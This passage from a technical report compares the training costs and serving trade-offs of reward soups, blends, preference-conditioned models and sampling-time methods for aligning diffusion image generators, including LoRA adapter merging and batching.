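| Sampling-time methods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 36 to 72 A100 hours per run, fixed-weight training would take 720 to 1,440 hours, a soup or blend 144 to 288, and a preference-conditioned model 72 to 144. Soups and blends use the same adapters, so a developer who has trained them for one can also offer the other. If the first ten fixed-weight models include the three single-reward extremes, the developer already has the adapters for a three-reward soup.

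Four rewards weighted in steps of 0.1 give 286 possible trade-offs, far more than ten. Fixed-weight training would need a separate run for each, while a soup or blend can cover them all with four adapters.

The figure for the preference-conditioned model is the least certain. One network has to learn a wider range of trade-offs with each added reward, so the second run may need more images than the first. Golan and colleagues show sample images for three rewards, but their hypervolume tests use only two.

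Training such a model also requires a score from every reward model for each image, for a total of 672,000 scores over the two runs, compared with 384,000 for the four single-reward runs. If one of the rewards is a large vision-language model, scoring could offset much of what the developer saves on generating images.

Storage matters much less. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a typical adapter for Stable Diffusion 3 takes 886 MiB, so four would fit in 3.5 GiB and 20 in about 17 GiB. Rank-4 adapters would usually be much smaller.

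### Merging adapters or keeping them separate

A server can merge a soup's adapters into the base weights for each request. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that a merged adapter adds no time to generation. But Yang and colleagues point out that the merged network can serve only that request until the server restores or replaces its weights. Two users who want balances of 70:30 and 60:40 would have to take turns or use separate copies of the network.

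*S-LoRA* (2023), which describes a system for language models, rejects merging for this reason when many adapters are in use. *A Note on LoRA* (2024) reserves merging for applications that need very low latency and run the same model on many GPUs. For a reward soup, merging could therefore suit a default balance that most users never change.

The merge itself can be quick. In Yang and colleagues' test, swapping an adapter took 100 milliseconds, compared with 430 for loading a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 3. But *SwiftDiffusion* (2024) reports that loading and merging adapters increased the time per image from 2.9 to 3.9 seconds. Caching helped little because users chose from a long list of rarely used style adapters. A reward system has only a few adapters and uses them constantly, so it can keep them all in GPU memory.

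Some servers start denoising with the base model while the adapter loads. With this method, Yang and colleagues reduced the delay from 0.5 to 0.05 seconds. The method is less suitable for reward adapters because they would have no influence on the first steps, when the layout forms.

The figures from Alibaba look worse. Requests took 23.6 seconds on average without an adapter, 39.2 with one, 40.4 with two and 44.7 with three. Zhang, Liao and colleagues attribute most of the increase to loading and merging the first adapter, but loading took only 4.4 seconds on average. The averages also come from separate sets of requests, which may have differed in image size or number of steps, so they don't show that an adapter makes the same image take 66% longer to generate.

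The alternative is to keep the adapters separate and add their outputs in each layer:

```
output = W x  +  c_1 * B_1 (A_1 x)  +  ...  +  c_M * B_M (A_M x)
```

This gives exactly the same soup as a correct merge, and the coefficients can differ for every image in a batch. Batching users with different adapters is usually awkward. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* explains that the server can multiply the whole batch by W at once but can't include each user's adapter in that multiplication.

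Reward soups are an easier case because all users share the same M adapters and differ only in their coefficients. *A Note on LoRA* describes how to stack many adapters and select one for each request with a mask of ones and zeros. Replacing the ones and zeros with each user's coefficients could let a single batch serve a different soup to every user. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, three rank-4 adapters would add 2.4% to the number of multiplications, and three adapters of rank 32, which Golan and colleagues use for Stable Diffusion 3.5, would add 19%.

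Full blending can use the same stack, but each user takes M places in the batch, one for each tuned model. Random blending takes one place and selects a new adapter at each step. Keeping the adapters separate matters even more for random blending, because 50 swaps of 100 milliseconds each would add 5 seconds to every image. Cheng and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.18 seconds.

A preference-conditioned model is the simplest to serve because the developer can merge its one adapter permanently, and users who want different balances of the rewards can share a batch. The other tuned models may require custom serving code. Yang and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that three serving systems for diffusion models, SGLang-Diffusion, vLLM-Omni and xDiT, did not yet support adapters well enough.

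### Keeping the reward models available

Sampling-time methods need every reward model for as long as the service runs. This takes up memory and can be expensive if a reward model is large or belongs to someone who charges for each score. Tuning two models, each on 96,000 images, takes 192,000 reward scores. At 400 scores per image, CoDe would use that many on 480 images, and Sample Reward Soups needs several times as many per image. Soups and blends need no reward model after training, so a developer can use an adapter that someone else tuned on a private reward.

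Sampling-time methods have an advantage when users bring their own style adapters. According to *SwiftDiffusion*, over 90% of requests to one commercial service used two adapters. A sampling-time method can treat the styled generator as its base model, while a soup or blend has to add its reward adapters to style adapters they weren't trained with. The developer would then need to check that the rewards still improve.
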